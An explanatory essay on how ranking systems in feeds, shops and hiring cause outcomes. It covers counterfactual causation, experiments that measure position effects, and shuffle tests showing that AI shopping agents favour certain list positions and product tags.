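# How machine rankings cause outcomes that look like independent choices, and why their effects are hard to predict

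## What a machine ranking is and when it counts as a cause

A ranking system is software that scores options and uses the scores to order them or to decide which ones people see. Search engines, online shops, social media feeds and recruitment departments depend on such systems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank job applicants by algorithm.

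A person usually makes the final choice from a machine ranking. A recruiter picks someone to interview, a shopper picks a kettle, or a reader opens one post and scrolls past forty others. These choices are independent in the sense that nobody forces them, but each person sees only the options the system presents, in the order it presents them, and a different order would often lead to a different choice. To tell whether the order changed a particular choice, an investigator needs to know how the software produced the list and have a definition of "cause" strict enough to apply.

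### From score to outcome

Engineers commonly divide recommendation into candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking, the three stages listed in *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommender systems. Tracing an outcome takes more steps, because people then act on the list and the system stores what they did.

A shop with millions of products cannot score each one in detail for every visitor, so it first gathers a small part of its stock with a fast, rough method. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual rule, which represents the user and each item as lists of numbers and keeps every item whose similarity to the user reaches some threshold. An item below the threshold gets no rank, so anyone who studies only the final order will miss its exclusion.

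The social network X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually good view of the next steps, since the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a post through the 2025 version. The software gathers some 1,700 posts for one user's feed and drops those that are more than 48 hours old, duplicates or already seen. For each remaining post a model predicts 15 probabilities: that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The score is a weighted sum,

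S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅,

where each p is a predicted probability and each w is the number of points X awards for that reaction. Multipliers then adjust the result. Under the default settings in the code, a reply by someone the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75 of its score, or about 56%.

Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities and the weights differ in kind. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. X's 2023 weights gave 13.5 points for a reply and 0.5 for a like, and a set the company published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. Such a change can reverse the order of two posts even if every forecast stays the same. Suppose the model gives one post a 4% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and another a 2% chance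 of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. With replies at 13.5, the first post scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.47. With replies at 5 and likes still at 0.5, the second scores higher, by 0.30 to 0.25.

Once applicants are sorted by score, two kinds of cut-off are common. Some systems keep everyone above a fixed mark. The hiring vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average 41.8% of applications fell short, and a hiring manager was unlikely to consider them further. Other systems keep a fixed number, say the top ten, so an applicant's result also depends on who else applied. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats applicant matching this way, as a process that returns an ordered shortlist rather than a separate yes or no for each person.

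The system then displays the ranked options. X, for example, inserts advertisements and about twenty other kinds of module at fixed positions among the ranked posts, so a post's place on the screen may differ from its place in the ranking. The chooser examines a few of the options, which researchers call the consideration set, and tends to favour those near the top, because position alone changes an option's chances of being chosen. Finally, the system records the click, purchase or hire as data for later rankings.

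An outsider can rarely reconstruct all of this afterward. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running code depends on something missing from the release they audited, including the ranking model and the live values of its weights. Those values can also differ between groups of users in an experiment, so two people who opened the app in the same minute may have seen lists ranked with different weights.

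### What the score predicts

The technical literature calls the quantity being scored "relevance", but designers often estimate it through stand-ins such as click rates, as Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fair ranking*. Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms* that such measures often reward instant gratification and leave out long-term costs, such as the spread of misinformation. Even a model that predicts clicks perfectly can produce a feed that its users would reject. Li and Gao cite an audit which found that X's feed amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want.

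Hiring scores have the same gap. The pymetrics software had applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random profiles in its database. The score therefore measured resemblance to current employees rather than ability to do the job. The two may go together if those employees are good at the job and the games capture why. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built a model for a Fortune 500 firm that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. That is closer to the recruiter's own target, but it still predicts the firm's decision more than the applicant's work.

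Systems with the same target can still rank people differently. Li and colleagues compared two systems that were both built to find people the firm would hire. One selected the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The other gave extra credit where the estimate was uncertain, to gather information about kinds of applicant the firm had rarely interviewed. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2% of the first system's selections for interview and 24.3% of the second's, compared with 9.4% of those chosen by the firm's human recruiters. An estimated 32% of the first system's selections and 27% of the second's would go on to be hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters'. Two defensible methods with similar results on the firm's own measure would therefore have sent very different groups of people to interview, so a vendor cannot defend one order as the only one the data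 allowed.

### Cause as a difference from what would have happened

David Hume wrote in 1748 that one thing causes another when, without the first, the second "never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis developed this into a theory in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives its simplest form, in which an event depends causally on an earlier one if it would not have happened without that earlier event. For a ranking, the counterfactual is what would have happened if the ranking had been different and everything else had been the same.

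Whoever claims that a ranking caused an outcome has to say which alternative ranking they are comparing it with. The alternative could be alphabetical order, random order, newest first, or the same system with one weight changed, and these can give opposite answers about whether the ranking was a cause. An applicant who lost under the software's ranking, for example, might also have lost under alphabetical order.

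"Everything else the same" is just as easy to get wrong. Suppose good reviews lift a hotel up a booking site's list and also bring in guests by word of mouth. To find the ranking's effect, we compare the guests the hotel had with the guests it would have had lower on the list with the same reviews. Lewis's rule is to hold the past fixed up to the moment of the change. This rules out reasoning from the effect back to its cause, as we would if we assumed that a lower position meant the reviews must have been worse. We would then credit the ranking with guests who came by word of mouth.

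Most rankings change the chance of an outcome without making it certain, so the definition also has to cover chances. Lewis imagined a bomb that explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks in ten minutes. Suppose someone turns a dial that lowers the number of clicks required, and the bomb explodes. On Lewis's account, turning the dial was a cause even though the bomb might have exploded anyway, because the chance of an explosion would otherwise have been much lower.

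### Two applicants and one place

Suppose a firm receives 200 applications for one job, and its software passes the top ten to a recruiter. Marta ranks tenth with a score of 0.81, and Jonas ranks eleventh with 0.80. If the score is an accurate probability of doing the job well, then 81 out of 100 people like Marta would do it well, and 80 out of 100 like Jonas. That gap could easily be noise, but because the cut-off falls between them, the recruiter reads Marta's application and nobody opens Jonas's.

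The recruiter reads all ten files with care, interviews four people and freely chooses to hire Marta. Another recruiter with the same files might have hired the applicant in third place, so Marta got the job ahead of that applicant because of the recruiter's judgement. Jonas was not among the ten, so he was excluded whichever of them the recruiter preferred. If his and Marta's scores had been swapped and nothing else had changed, he would have been among the ten and she would not. The ranking therefore caused his exclusion and was also a condition of her success.

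From tenth place, Jonas might still have lost the job to someone else, but the cut-off certainly reduced his chance of getting it to zero. That chance would otherwise have been one in ten, if the recruiter was equally likely to choose any of the ten candidates. People who feel wronged by a ranking often claim that they lost the job because of it, when the evidence shows only that they lost a chance at it.

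The counterfactual test also identifies causes that nobody would complain about, so it does not settle which causes deserve blame. If Marta had not applied, Jonas would have ranked tenth. If the firm had asked for eleven names, or used a fixed cutoff of 0.5, both would have gone through.

A ranked list can have much the same effect without a cut-off. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) imagine six job applicants: three men who score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women who score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. They assume, as is standard in search research, that the attention given to the applicant in position j is proportional to 1/log(1 + j). If first place receives 1 unit of attention, the men average 0.71 and the women 0.39, although the groups' average scores differ by 0.03. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, but in relative terms their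 formula gives about 45% less.

### Four claims that people run together

"The algorithm did it" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the ranking *influenced* the choice, which means it changed some option's chances of being chosen. We can test this by changing the order while keeping the chooser and the options the same. Marta's place at the bottom of the shortlist may have lowered her chances if the recruiter was tired by the tenth file, even though she got the job.

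A ranking *determined* the outcome if, once the list existed, nothing the chooser was in a position to do would have changed it. The ranking determined Jonas's exclusion but not Marta's hire. Whether a ranking determines an outcome depends as much on the office as on the software, because it matters whether the recruiter can open the eleventh file and whether anyone ever does. Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, far too many to read. For smaller applicant pools, Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which applicants from the bottom half of the ranking still reached the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time, so a low rank reduced their chances without ruling them out.

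A ranking can also be *one of several sufficient causes*. Suppose the job requires a licence that Jonas lacks, and a separate check, run on all 200 applicants at the same moment as the ranking, also removes him. He would have been excluded without the ranking, so by the simple test the ranking was not a cause. By the same test the licence check was not a cause either, which leaves his exclusion with no cause. Courts face this problem too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they generally hold each wrongdoer liable when either act alone would have done the harm. The answer changes if the firm checks licences only for people on the shortlist. In that case nobody checked whether Jonas had a licence, and the ranking alone caused his exclusion, even though the check would have removed him if he had been shortlisted. Philosophers call this preemption.

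Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame* defines the degree of responsibility of a shared cause as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that cause made the difference. In an election won 11–0, five votes must switch before any single vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When two filters act simultaneously, one must be removed before the other makes a difference, so each has a degree of 1/2. The degree measures how much the outcome depended on that cause, and it does not measure fault.

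The remaining claim is that the ranking's makers *intended* the result. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. A shop that moves its own kettles to the top of the page intended the extra sales if it would be equally happy with another layout that guaranteed them. But a guarantee that a different ordering would also exclude Jonas wouldn't make that ordering any better for his software vendor, which wanted ten good names and had no interest in him. His exclusion was a side effect, which *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) also distinguishes from an intended outcome. The vendor did know for certain that a list of ten would leave somebody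 in eleventh place, and Ward and colleagues note that lawyers have a wider notion, indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects of this sort.

Whether a ranking caused harm does not depend on whether the company intended it. Companies accused over a ranking tend to answer that they never meant the harm, which may be true.

### An AI agent as ranker or as chooser

An AI agent is a language model that searches, compares and chooses on a user's behalf, or completes a purchase or other task. It can either produce a ranking or choose from one. When it ranks, it replaces the scoring formula. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) tests language models that reorder a pool of films into a top-ten list for someone who has described their tastes in conversation. One version of the test puts all 6,924 titles in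 the catalogue into a single prompt. X uses its own language model, Grok, in a supporting role. When the company switches that layer on, Grok labels posts as spam or violent, and filters remove them. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of "spam" in the code, because the model makes that judgement.

An agent acts as a chooser when it makes the choice in place of a recruiter or shopper. For example, a user asks an agent for a kettle, and the agent queries a shop, receives a ranked list and buys a kettle from it. Two machine steps lead to this purchase, the shop's ranking and the agent's choice, and the counterfactual test applies to each separately.

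Investigators can re-run software, but they can't have a recruiter who has already read the files judge them again as if for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues re-ran the pymetrics models to find the results applicants would have had at positions they never applied to.

### Finding out what would have happened

For human choosers, then, we have to estimate the counterfactual by comparison. Comparing options at the top of a list with those at the bottom is usually misleading. The top options do better, but a reasonably good ranking also puts better options at the top. This is an example of what statisticians call confounding, where something that affects both the ranking and the outcome, in this case quality, can make one falsely appear to cause the other.

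Counting clicks can greatly overstate a recommender's effect. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied clicks on Amazon's product recommendations. A shopper who looks at a winter hat and clicks on the recommended gloves may have wanted gloves already and would have found them by searching. To separate such clicks from the rest, they used sudden surges of visits to particular products. They concluded that the recommendations caused only about a quarter of the traffic that passed through them, and their method was more likely to overestimate that share than underestimate it. Counting every click would therefore have overstated the recommendations' effect about fourfold.

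A randomised experiment removes the problem by letting chance set the order. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each visitor, whether the hat page recommends gloves or something else. Because the toss is unrelated to who wants gloves, the two groups are alike on average in every other way, and any difference in glove sales beyond what chance would explain comes from the recommendation. Sometimes an organisation randomises without meaning to run an experiment. The firm that Li and colleagues studied randomly assigned applicants to first-round screeners, some of whom were stricter than others, so similar applicants faced different standards by chance. The applicants whom the strict screeners let through did no better afterwards than those whom the lenient ones let through, which suggests that the stricter screeners were no better at spotting talent.

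Experiments of this kind measure average effects. Suppose a firm had a thousand pairs of near-equal applicants and tossed a coin to decide who in each pair was ranked tenth and who eleventh. It would learn how many jobs the cut-off moves from the applicants ranked eleventh to those ranked tenth, but not whether Jonas would have been hired.

Feedback loops add a further difficulty, because choices made from one ranking become data that shape the next. Tabibian and colleagues describe how a high position on social media brings a post more likes, which then lead the ranking model to place it high again. Patro and colleagues add that early exposure can affect an item's popularity long afterwards. In hiring, the loop works partly through missing data. Marta's success enters the firm's records, but nobody interviewed Jonas, so there is no result to show that the model underrated him. *Fairness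 in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) notes that screening models train on past hiring decisions. A gap of 0.01 between two kinds of applicant this year may therefore be wider next year even if the applicants don't change, and a one-week experiment would miss most of that effect.

### The order of the questions

An investigator can save a good deal of work by taking the questions in sequence, since an early answer often narrows the later ones.

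1. Did the order change this choice? If the same option would have won from any position, the order of the list is not what needs explaining, though an earlier cut-off may be.
2. Did someone steer it? A seller may have tuned a listing to climb, or a platform may have favoured its own goods.
3. Was the reviewer independent? A human signature at the end proves little if the human approves whatever stands first.
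4. Were separate decisions linked? Ten rejections from ten employers look like ten judgements, and they may come from one vendor's model.
5. Could anyone have foreseen the result? Feedback loops make this hard even for people who hold all the code and data.
6. Who answers for it: the maker of the software, the firm that set the cut-off, or the person who made the final pick?

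## Measuring how far position in a list changes what people choose

The position effect is the change in an option's chance of being chosen that is due only to its place in the list. Click counts alone cannot measure it, because a good ranking puts better options at the top. Investigators have to compare the same option, or options that are alike on average, in different places.

### Looking and liking

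Before people click on an item, they have to look at it and then like what they see. In the examination model, which search researchers use to correct click data, the two chances multiply:

chance of a click = chance of looking × chance of liking

The chance that someone looks at an item depends only on its position, and the chance that they like it once they look depends only on the item. Suppose a shop lists kettle A above kettle B, and each appeals to 20% of the people who look at it. If 90% of visitors look at first place and 30% look at second, A gets clicks from 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of visitors and B from 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. Swapping the kettles would give B the 18% and A the 6%, because the difference comes entirely from position. A manager who treats clicks as a measure of quality will wrongly conclude that A is three times as good as B and leave it on top.

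The swap also measures the position effect. A's clicks fell to a third, so people look at second place a third as often as first. On this model the ratio would be the same for any kettle, so the shop can compare products fairly by tripling the clicks of whichever is listed second. But the shop cannot tell from clicks alone how many people looked. If 45% looked at first place and 15% at second, and each kettle appealed to 40% of those who looked at it, the clicks would again be 18% and 6%.

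Eye tracking can help distinguish what people look at from what they like. Thorsten Joachims and colleagues used it in 2005 to study how people read search results, and concluded that clicks are informative but biased. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024) describes a 2007 eye-tracking study by Guan and Cutrell, which found that people tend to look at the top items first and rarely look at those near the bottom. In 2008 Nick Craswell and colleagues altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared several explanations of the clicks. A simple decline in attention down the page fitted poorly. For the top few results, a better explanation was that people read downwards and stop at the first result worth clicking. If so, an item's clicks also depend on the items above it, which the examination model leaves out.

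### Shuffling the whole list

Listing items in random order breaks the link between their quality and their position. Few companies want to show customers a shuffled list, but the travel site Expedia did so in an experiment and released the data. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches made between November 2012 and June 2013. About a third of them returned hotels in random order.

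In the shuffled lists, the average hotel got a click about 4% of the time. Ursu compared hotels in different places with those in 21st place or lower, allowing for price, star rating and other visible features:

| Place in the shuffled list | Extra chance of a click, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 6.2 |
| 6–10 | 2.7 |
| 11–15 | 1.4 |
| 16–20 | 0.8 |

Once people had clicked on a hotel, its position in the list made no measurable difference to whether they booked it. Hotels higher in the list got more bookings only because more people clicked on them. A hotel's position is therefore unlikely to explain why a customer opened its page but didn't book.

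In Expedia's normal order, by contrast, people who clicked on a high-ranked hotel were also more likely to book it, probably because Expedia had put the more suitable hotels at the top. Without the shuffled lists, an analyst could easily have attributed these bookings to position too.

Ursu also estimated the position effect in dollars, using a model in which people keep opening hotel listings as long as the likely benefit exceeds the effort. The dissertation put the average cost of going one place further down the list at $2.64, and the published version, *The Power of Rankings*, lowered it to $1.92. Earlier estimates, made without randomly ordered lists, were as high as $35.

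Expedia's release contains only searches with at least one click, so it leaves out anyone who saw a shuffled list and clicked nothing. It also includes a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that this sampling changes the total numbers of clicks and bookings but not the comparison between positions. Even so, the results describe only people who clicked on something, and they may have been more patient than those who didn't.

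### Swapping search results

Shuffling a list makes it much less useful and normally needs the platform's cooperation. Swapping two results near the top does less damage. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this without the platforms' cooperation by building a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results on participants' own computers.

Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random and displayed it, usually within about 40 milliseconds. On Google there were seven arrangements. One left the page unchanged, and the others swapped two of the top three ordinary results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or combined a swap with hiding. If someone reloaded the page or repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement. The researchers discarded each participant's first four days of clicks,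 in case people behaved differently while still conscious of the study.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost all of them on Google. They clicked the first result 43% of the time when it was in its usual place. When the extension swapped it with the second result, that rate fell to 24%, a relative loss of about 44%. When the extension swapped it with the third, the rate fell by 27 percentage points, to about 16%. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it dropped to third.

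Whichever result was listed first got the most clicks on average. But the result Google had originally ranked first got more clicks in that position than the results that replaced it, so the ranking also reflected real differences in relevance.

These figures allow a rough check of the examination model. If the model is right, people look at second place 56% as often as first, and at third place 61% as often as second, so third place should get about 34% as many looks as first. The top result should then get about 15% of clicks when moved to third place, and it got 16%. The model did less well when the third result took first place, because the second result gained clicks without moving. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest that the weaker result above it drew fewer clicks, which fits the idea that people read down the list and stop when satisfied.

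Page layout added to the effect of order. For the 3.2% of searches where Google showed a shopping box, the researchers compared a page without ads or boxes with a page that had them and also moved the first result to second place. Together, these changes reduced clicks on that result by 66%.

The researchers had approached the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for Google's users in general. But the European Commission, in its 2017 decision against Google over shopping results, reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The Bing results are weak evidence because they come from only about 600 searches. The experiment also did not measure whether the order of results changes anything after the click, such as how people vote.

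### When nobody randomised

Investigators often have only records of past choices to work from. To measure the effect of position, they then need a case where items happened to move up or down the list for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Near-ties in score can help show how much position affects choices. Search engines place ads partly by score, and when two scores are almost equal, which ad ranks higher is more or less a matter of chance, as it was when Marta beat Jonas by 0.01. Narayanan and Kalyanam used near-ties between search ads to compare positions, and found that the first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second, according to *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022). Ads in the second slot got only about 0.023 clicks per showing, so the gain was 21%. This method requires access to the scores, and its results apply only to near-ties.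 Position may matter less where one option is clearly better than the next.

Past changes to a ranking are another source of evidence. If a search engine listed a page third in March and first in April for the same query, the difference in clicks may measure the effect of position, provided the page's appeal didn't change in between.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-Door Criterion*, used an automated method to search the nine months of Amazon browsing data from their earlier study for natural experiments. If a hat page recommends gloves, a cold spell would raise both visits to the hat and direct visits to the gloves, meaning those that did not come through the link. They therefore kept only periods in which visits to the hat varied independently of direct visits to the gloves. Nothing seemed to be driving demand for both during those periods, so they could treat clicks on the link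 as an effect of the recommendation. As in the earlier study, they found that much of the traffic credited to recommendations would have come anyway, this time 50% to 80%, depending on the type of product. The method assumes that whatever makes people want the gloves also shows up in direct visits, so it would miss a source of demand that appeared only in clicks on the link.

The effect of position is even harder to measure in personalised feeds. A video platform bases its recommendations on what people watched before, which also reflects what they will want next. If the platform always shows the same recommendations to people with the same history, its records contain nobody with that history who saw different ones.

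Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, prove that an estimate is still possible under certain conditions. Suppose Ana and Ben each watched five hours of cooking videos last week, but the week before, Ana watched ten hours and Ben watched none. If the platform changes its recommendations gradually, it will show Ana more cooking videos than Ben this week. With many such pairs, an investigator could compare people who have the same recent viewing but different recommendations.

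This method works only if viewing varies unpredictably for several periods in a row and the platform responds to that variation. It also assumes that last week's viewing captures everything about Ana's earlier habits that still affects what she watches, which is easy to doubt. If Ana is simply the keener cook, the method will attribute the effect of her enthusiasm to the recommendations. A company or claimant who relies on such an estimate should have to defend this assumption.

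### Effort or trust

People may favour the top of a list because scrolling and reading take effort, or because they have learned that websites put better things first. Researchers call these explanations search cost and belief. Both can produce the same clicks. But if a shop starts putting poor products at the top, shoppers who are saving effort will keep choosing from there, while those who trusted the order will gradually learn to look further down.

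Ursu used a feature of Expedia's pages to find evidence that effort affects clicks. The site reserved certain places, including the fifth, for offers of a discounted hotel whose name the customer could not see. When one of these offers appeared in fifth place, the hotel ranked fifth moved down to sixth place on the screen, and its click rate was about two percentage points lower. Since the hotel's rank had not changed, Ursu concluded that the extra effort put people off.

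The result is barely distinguishable from chance. The argument also assumes that people judge a hotel by its rank among the hotels, but someone who trusts the fifth line of a page more than the sixth would behave the same way.

Randomizing the order does not rule out trust in the ranking either, because people who do not know that a list is random may still trust the top. Fong and colleagues therefore told some participants that the order was random. They had 961 people choose one product from a list of ten, ten times over, for small cash rewards. Each product had a visible value and a hidden one, and participants gave up a point to reveal the hidden value. For some participants, the products with high hidden values tended to be near the top. Others saw a random order, and about half of them were told so.

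People who knew the order was random still clicked more at the top. Trust in the ranking cannot explain this, but effort or the habit of reading downwards can. People favoured the top more strongly when the order was informative. This difference was absent in the first round, so they learned it during the experiment. Fong and colleagues attribute 35% of the gap between first and tenth place in the informative lists to the effort of searching and 65% to the belief that higher items are better. The split depends on the model, and in a simpler one that treats every step down the list alike, effort accounts for slightly more than belief.

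Participants who saw a random list behaved much the same whether or not they knew it was random, so they do not seem to have brought much trust in rankings to this unfamiliar task. Customers of a site they use every week may well have some trust in its rankings. In a second experiment, with 3,533 people, Fong and colleagues changed an informative order to a random one without warning, and participants kept favouring the top for several rounds. Researchers running a short test on a real website could mistake the effect of this leftover trust for the effect of effort.

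Leaving out learning can make estimates of harm too high. In one version of the second experiment, the two products with the lowest hidden values moved to the top of the list. A model that left out learning predicted that shoppers would lose 3.3% of the benefit they got from their choices, while a model that included it predicted a loss of 0.84%.

An investigator asking why someone made a particular choice last year can usually include the effect of trust in the ranking when measuring the effect of position, since the chooser probably trusted the ranking too. Someone estimating the harm from a bad ranking over several years has to allow for people learning how much to trust it. How much of the effect comes from visibility and how much from beliefs also varies with the setting. For display advertisements, *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* (Dubé, Morozov and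 colleagues, 2026) finds that visibility explains most of the effect and changed beliefs explain a smaller but significant share. AI agents don't scroll through lists as people do, so their position effects need separate tests.

### From one swap to a platform's power

A swap measures the effect of one change to a list. Regulators may also want to know how much a platform could change people's behaviour if it tried. Hardt and colleagues call this performative power and define it as

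P = max over f in F of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here F is the set of changes the platform could make, such as different ways of scoring items, and n is the number of people. For each person u, z(u) is what that person does now and z_f(u) is what they would do after change f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The sum adds up these differences for everyone, and dividing by n gives the average. Performative power is therefore the average change in behaviour under whichever available change has the largest effect. (Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single change is the largest.)

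A search engine could swap its top two results, so its performative power, the greatest effect it could have, is at least as large as the effect of that swap. A measured position effect therefore gives a lower bound on performative power. In the Google experiment, swapping the first and second results gave a bound of 0.19 for those participants' searches, and swapping the first and third raised it to 0.27.

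The true figure could be much higher, partly because a position effect is an average, so opposite reactions cancel out. Suppose a swap lowers the chance of clicking on an item by 30 percentage points for half of the users and raises it by 10 for the other half. The average chance falls by only 10 points, even though the average size of the change, regardless of direction, is 20. The bound also doesn't account for where the lost clicks went.

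Hardt and colleagues' proof assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another person chooses. This assumption is reasonable for most web searches but doubtful on a social network, where people share posts with each other. Such effects between people, called interference, can also spoil a platform's own experiments.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use an example to estimate how much traffic a business could lose when it drops down the search results. A price-comparison site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and 70% of those come while it is in one of the top two places. They had measured a 66% loss when demotion was combined with ads and boxes, but they reduce this by a fifth, to about 53%, because the effect may be smaller in second place. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 gives about 30% of the site's traffic that Google could redirect.

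That figure describes what Google could do to such a site. Showing that Google had actually changed the ranking would require separate evidence. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm. Redirecting traffic might leave shoppers worse or better off, depending on the quality of the service it went to.

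## Testing whether an AI agent's choice came from the order of its options

Investigators can test an AI agent far more directly than a person, because an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can choose from the same options a thousand times, each time in a different order, to show whether order affects its choices. Recreating the conditions of the original choice is harder, because a different model version, page format or instruction can enlarge, remove or even reverse the effect of order.

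### From a request to a purchase

An agent that shops for a kettle writes a search query, receives a ranked list, reads it, compares some of the products and takes a final action, such as putting one in the basket. Order can affect the outcome at each of these steps.

The wording of the query partly determines which products the agent can choose, since "kettle" and "quiet electric kettle" return different lists. A limit on the number of results then excludes lower-ranked products, as the cut-off excluded Jonas. For example, the web-search agents in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) received at most ten results per search and could search at most twice before choosing, so they could not choose a page that ranked eleventh for both queries.

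Some agents read the list as text, either the web page's code or a structured list of names, prices and ratings. Others work from an image of the page. Either way, the agent may receive only part of what the shop returned. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave agents only the code for the part of the page visible on the screen, so an agent had to scroll to learn about anything lower down.

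When an agent opens product pages one after another, the last page it reads may influence its choice more or less than the first. If sellers reply to an agent's request one at a time, the order of their offers could have a similar effect. An agent that has to answer with a product's number may also favor certain numbers.

Most experiments fix the list of options in advance and test only the comparison and the final choice. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), for instance, has an AI assistant choose among five hotels but leaves out the search that would normally produce those five. Even if order made no difference among the five, the order of results in a real search might keep a sixth hotel off the list.

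### The shuffle test

A tester can find out whether order affects an agent's choice by keeping the options and their descriptions fixed and having the agent choose many times, with the options in a new random order each time. The tester then compares how often the agent picks the same option from different positions. Expedia's shuffled hotel lists used the same method with customers instead of an agent.

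Take two identical kettles, A and B, with the same photograph, price, rating and description. An investigator runs the agent 200 times and gets these results:

| Order on the page | Agent picks A | Agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A first (100 runs) | 70 | 30 |
| B first (100 runs) | 30 | 70 |

The agent picked whichever kettle came first in 140 of the 200 runs. An agent indifferent to order would do so about 100 times, and chance alone would rarely produce a number below 86 or above 114. Moving a kettle from second place to first raises its chance of being picked from 30% to 70%, a position effect of 40 percentage points. The sales totals don't show this effect, since each kettle sold 100 times.

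The investigator can also use these figures to estimate how likely it is that a single purchase depended on the order. Suppose the agent bought kettle A when A was listed first. In every 100 runs with A first, the agent buys A in 70. With A second, it would buy A in only 30, so at most 30 of those 70 purchases would still have happened if the order had been swapped. At least 40 of the 70, or 57%, depended on the order. The investigator can't tell whether this particular purchase was one of them, but it probably was.

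Rerunning the agent once with the options in a different order proves little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The agent may pick a different kettle even when nothing on the page has changed. The investigator should therefore also repeat the original order many times to see how often the agent makes the same choice. Trying every order is impractical for longer lists, since eight products can be arranged in 40,320 ways, but a random sample of orders is enough.

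### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ran this test on shopping agents in a mock online shop called ACES. They took eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines, and displayed each set in two rows of four. The agent received an image of the page and an instruction to buy something that would suit a typical person. It could not open product pages, so all its information about the products came from the image.

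Allouah and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025 and still report strong position effects that vary between companies and between versions of a model. A poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, lists the models as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The figures below are for three earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which the October 2025 version gives detailed estimates.

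For each category, the researchers generated 500 pages. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a warning that few were left. They then fitted a model in which every product has a score U, and the chance that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

The score adds up separate contributions from position, tags, price, rating, number of reviews and the product itself. Because the researchers randomized everything except the product, they could treat each of the other contributions as a causal effect.

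If eight identical products filled the page, an agent indifferent to order would choose from each position 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply something very different:

| Model | Most favoured position | Least favoured position | Choices from the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% | 74% |
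| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% | 59% |

All three models favoured the top row but differed on the columns, so no single position was best for every agent. A seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales to Claude or GPT-4.1. With Gemini, the same move was worth a price rise of only 17%. (*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) uses price in a similar way, to measure how strongly sellers' cues sway an agent.)

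Tags also affected the models' choices. An "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it from 10% to between 8% and 9%. These estimates hold position fixed, so a seller might still gain from an advertisement that moved the product to the top row. An investigator who shuffles a real list should keep each tag on its product, or the test will mix the effect of the tag with the effect of position.

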